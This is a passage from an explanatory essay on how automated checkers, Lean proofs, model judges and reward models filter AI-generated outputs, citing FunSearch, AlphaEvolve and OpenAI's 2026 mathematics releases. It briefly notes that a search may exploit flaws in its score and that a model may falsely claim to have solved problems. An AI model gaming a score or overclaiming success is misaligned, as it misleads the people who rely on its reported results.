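Some systems use the checker's results to guide the next attempt. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, had a language model write short programs, then ran and scored each one. It put some of the best programs into the prompt and asked for a better one. The system found a set of 512 points, no three of them in a line, in an eight-dimensional space where each coordinate has only three possible values. The previous record was 496. A computer can check such a set exactly, so the useless programs the model wrote along the way did not make the result less reliable.

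If a search keeps only the highest-scoring programs, they soon become variations on one idea. FunSearch therefore divided its programs into separate groups and periodically replaced the weaker groups with copies of good programs from the stronger ones.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, works on larger programs in a similar way. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method for such matrices. These successes depend on problems whose solutions can be scored quickly and accurately. The search optimises whatever the score measures, so exploiting a flaw in the score can become the easiest way to raise it.

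### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually strictly. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer verifies every step. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as never accepting an incorrect solution, unlike program tests and model judges. OpenAI has released mathematical work both with and without this check.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model wrote a Lean version of each argument and that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

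A later release was far larger and less thoroughly checked. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and 127 of the 372 solutions came with machine-checkable proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such proofs.

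OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing a set of 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), all three came from a group without Lean proofs. The company also revised 14 others.

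Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that somebody has found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even a low rate of false claims per problem could make many of the published results false, because the model failed on about nine problems in ten. If it wrongly claimed success on 1% of the problems it hadn't solved, that would produce about 36 false solutions, or roughly one in ten of the 372. OpenAI hasn't published the failed problems, which makes the real rate harder to estimate.

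Human checking is slow in comparison. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning for an average result, while many of the papers are over 100 pages long.

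A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean version accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof is then easy and correct, but it doesn't establish the intended claim. Somebody still has to read the definitions and judge whether the result matters. That is much less work than checking every step, so machine checking helps mathematicians but doesn't replace them.

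### Research ideas and model judges

Most creative work has no automatic checker like Lean. In a 2024 study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had more than 100 researchers in natural language processing write or review research ideas. The reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from a language model, rated the model's ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the resulting papers. Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, which erased the model's lead and reversed it on several measures. Reviewers who only read an idea can see that it is unusual more easily than they can judge whether it works. Carrying out the idea is a much better check, but at 100 hours per idea it is too slow for thousands of candidates.

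Model judges are much cheaper, but they make many mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to mathematics problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Asking nine times and taking the majority verdict didn't help, because it raised both figures, to 95.5% and 53%. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. But on GPQA, the science test, majority verdicts added nearly five percentage points when there were 64 candidates.

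Reward models and other scoring systems also vary in accuracy from task to task. Weaver combines the scores of many judges and reward models. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct on 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it was correct on only about 43%, less than a single call to one judge. Choosing the better method for each task therefore required testing both on problems with known answers.

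Picking the highest-scoring answer also becomes riskier as the number of candidates grows. Suppose 30% of answers are right and a reward model scores them 9 out of 10. Nearly all wrong answers score lower, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and scores 10. The highest-scoring of ten answers will be right about 96% of the time. The highest-scoring of 1,000 will be right only 37% of the time, because the batch will probably include a wrong answer that scores 10. With 5,000 candidates, the system will almost always pick a wrong answer. Iyengar proves more generally that, with enough candidates, accuracy depends only on the share of right answers among those with the highest scores. The Weaver comparison stopped at 64 candidates, which may be too few to reveal rare scoring errors of this kind.

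### Good outputs that the checker throws away

Checkers also reject good candidates. In one of Iyengar's examples, an AI agent fixed 32.5% of a set of software faults with one attempt at each. When a model judge had to approve each fix first, the figure fell to 25.1%. Rejecting a correct fix does less harm if the agent can try again, so the best policy was to use no judge when the agent had one attempt, a lenient judge when it had two, and a stricter judge when it had four or more.

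Some checkers are especially likely to reject unusual outputs. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, is a simple substitute for a real checker. If 60% of attempts give the same wrong answer and 2% give the right one, more attempts make the wrong answer more certain to win. With thousands of attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a right answer to 98% of the MATH problems, but voting picked the right one only about 43% of the time. Choosing the output with the highest average log probability per token has a similar bias. With 100 programs per problem from an improved version of Codex, this method solved 44.5% of the programming problems, while running the tests on all 100 programs solved 77.5%.

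In fiction, a judge's preferences can have the same effect. Reward models learn from human raters, who may give no credit for originality, as in West and Potts's poetry test. Suppose a model writes 100 stories, of which 30 are failures, 60 are competent and familiar, and 10 are good and original. A judge that prefers the familiar will pick a familiar story every time if it has to choose the best one. If it only rejects the 30 failures and the software picks one of the rest at random, the user gets an original story one time in seven.
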